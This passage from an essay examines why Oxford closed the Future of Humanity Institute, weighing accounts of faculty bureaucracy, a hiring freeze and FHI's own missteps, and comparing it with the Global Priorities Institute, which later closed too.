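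Students on FHI's DPhil scholarships were in a safer position because they belonged to the departments that had admitted them, so the closure shouldn't have ended their degrees. Open Philanthropy's last known grant for new places dates from February 2020, and anyone who started that autumn would have been finishing, or close to it, by April 2024. Students still working on their theses would have lost an office and a group of colleagues, but it is unclear whether any lost funding. Neither FHI nor the university seems to have published an account of what happened to them.

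### Explanations for the breakdown

Sandberg calls FHI's last years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy." FHI wanted to move fast, but the faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. Bostrom's statement, reprinted by the Oxford Times, mentions "a pressure to conform" and a "death by bureaucracy." He told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and finding a replacement 40 years later. He also wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. All the former staff Ough interviewed believed the faculty intended the freeze and its other measures to throttle their work.

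Some of the rules affected scholars even before the freeze. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. Research scholars had complained in 2020 that they had too few experts to learn from. If Sandberg is right, the university was partly to blame for that too, but the difficulty of hiring outside philosophy wouldn't explain why one of the program's few philosophers had the same complaint.

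Other former staff think FHI caused much of its own trouble. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its early administrators, wrote in a comment quoted by Ough that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, as long as it followed the right process or told the right person first. The administrator was soon working overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that this might not have worked later, when both sides were angrier.

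The offenses that Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without risk assessments. Once, they forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, and the faculty paid the monthly bill. FHI also made at least one bigger mistake when it asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. Staff said this was badly received.

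In his letter, Cotton-Barratt gently put a good part of the responsibility on Bostrom. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and prioritised his own research over FHI's relationship with the university. Sandberg, who is otherwise critical of the faculty, admits that FHI invested too little in that relationship and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. He also thinks FHI kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

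These admissions deserve more weight than the complaints about the faculty, because they come from people who helped build FHI and had little to gain by criticizing it. But they don't clear the faculty. carrickflynn, who also had to manage the relationship and remembers the job as being caught between "a belt grinder and another bigger belt grinder," takes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously but divides the blame differently.

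Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. FHI also grew larger than the faculty that housed it and came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The RSP must have looked especially odd to the faculty, since its scholars chose their own subjects and some produced forum posts or forecasting websites instead of journal articles.

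After the closure, an online commenter passed on gossip that relations broke down largely because the RSP and the AI governance team hired a lot of junior people, which the university disliked. Another commenter, who also claimed some knowledge of events, called this misleading and only a small part of the story. The timing gives the rumor a little support, since FHI had been in the faculty for 15 years before the freeze and its big expansion began in 2018. But a new faculty chair also arrived in 2018, and several staff told Ough that relations got worse after that. The chair declined to comment.

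FHI's growth probably turned a tolerable problem into a serious one. An institute of 40 people needs far more help from its faculty's administrators than an institute of four, and FHI had already been annoying those administrators for years. This would explain a good deal of friction, and perhaps a temporary pause in hiring, but not why the faculty kept the freeze in place for more than three years instead of, for example, agreeing on a maximum number of staff.

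The university's statement doesn't help answer that question. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson also acknowledged FHI's important contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Ough sent Oxford detailed questions and received the same statement, which doesn't mention the freeze, the review, the unspent money or any criticism of FHI.

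Bostrom reported a more specific reason, that the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. This fits Sandberg's remark that the faculty had too few administrators to handle FHI's hiring. The explanation would be more convincing if FHI had been short of money. Donors might have been glad to pay for more administrators, though it is unclear whether anyone proposed this.

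In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology together with a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim and used a slur. The university suspended him while it investigated, then let him return to his duties that August. Bostrom told Ough that when he asked the university, it said the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email can't have caused the freeze, which began about two years before it became public.

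### The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the obvious comparison because it belonged to the same faculty. It opened in 2018 and studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics. jtm pointed out that it also used the same offices as FHI and had some of the same funders, yet could still hire. Another forum user replied with some less awkward explanations for the freeze, and jtm answered them:

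- The whole university had paused hiring because of the pandemic. jtm replied that the freeze in question applied to FHI specifically, and that GPI went on recruiting long after early 2021.
- Money was tight, and Oxford had to choose which institutes to support. But FHI relied heavily on donors, who were still making grants.
- The 2022 review was probably one that every department went through. Conversations with colleagues and an email from the faculty had convinced jtm that it concerned FHI alone.
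- GPI could hire only because the Forethought Foundation, a related nonprofit, helped it get around the faculty. As far as jtm knew, most or all of GPI's staff were university employees.

The last objection has some merit, because GPI could pay for some things without going through Oxford's accounts. Open Philanthropy sent £2,065,000 for GPI's operating costs through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university, at some point after August 2022. A later £2,395,000 went through both the charity and the university, according to Open Philanthropy. But FHI may have had a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. *barkbellowroar's quick takes* summarises the charity's accounts for the year to June 2022 and notes that FHI and GPI had together overspent on office costs. Neither arrangement would have let FHI give a new scholar a university contract.

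GPI was also much easier for a philosophy faculty to understand. Ough calls it less zany than FHI and "more academically legible." The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists many articles in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and other leading philosophy journals, which Bowerman thought the faculty valued. GPI also changed directors, whereas Bostrom directed FHI for all 19 years. Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded the founding director, Hilary Greaves, according to *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

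GPI also took in beginners, through a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and a program for people about to start economics PhDs, whose alumni went on to places such as Stanford, MIT and Chicago. This counts against the rumor about junior staff, at least in its simplest form, because if the faculty had objected to junior people as such, GPI should have had trouble too. But GPI's trainees were on a conventional path to a PhD, and there may have been fewer of them.

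When Ough's article came out in November 2024, one could still cite the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as a similar institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its website gives no reason, and the forum discussion that barkbellowroar started about the closure didn't establish one. The comparison still shows that the freeze singled out FHI, because GPI could recruit for years while FHI mostly couldn't. But now that GPI has closed too, we can't assume that a more cooperative and conventional FHI would still be open.

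People in that discussion also listed what was left in Oxford, and nobody mentioned a program like the RSP. Forethought still worked there but had become a separate organization focused on advanced AI. The Oxford Martin School had an AI governance group that included a few former FHI affiliates, and the student effective altruism society was still running.
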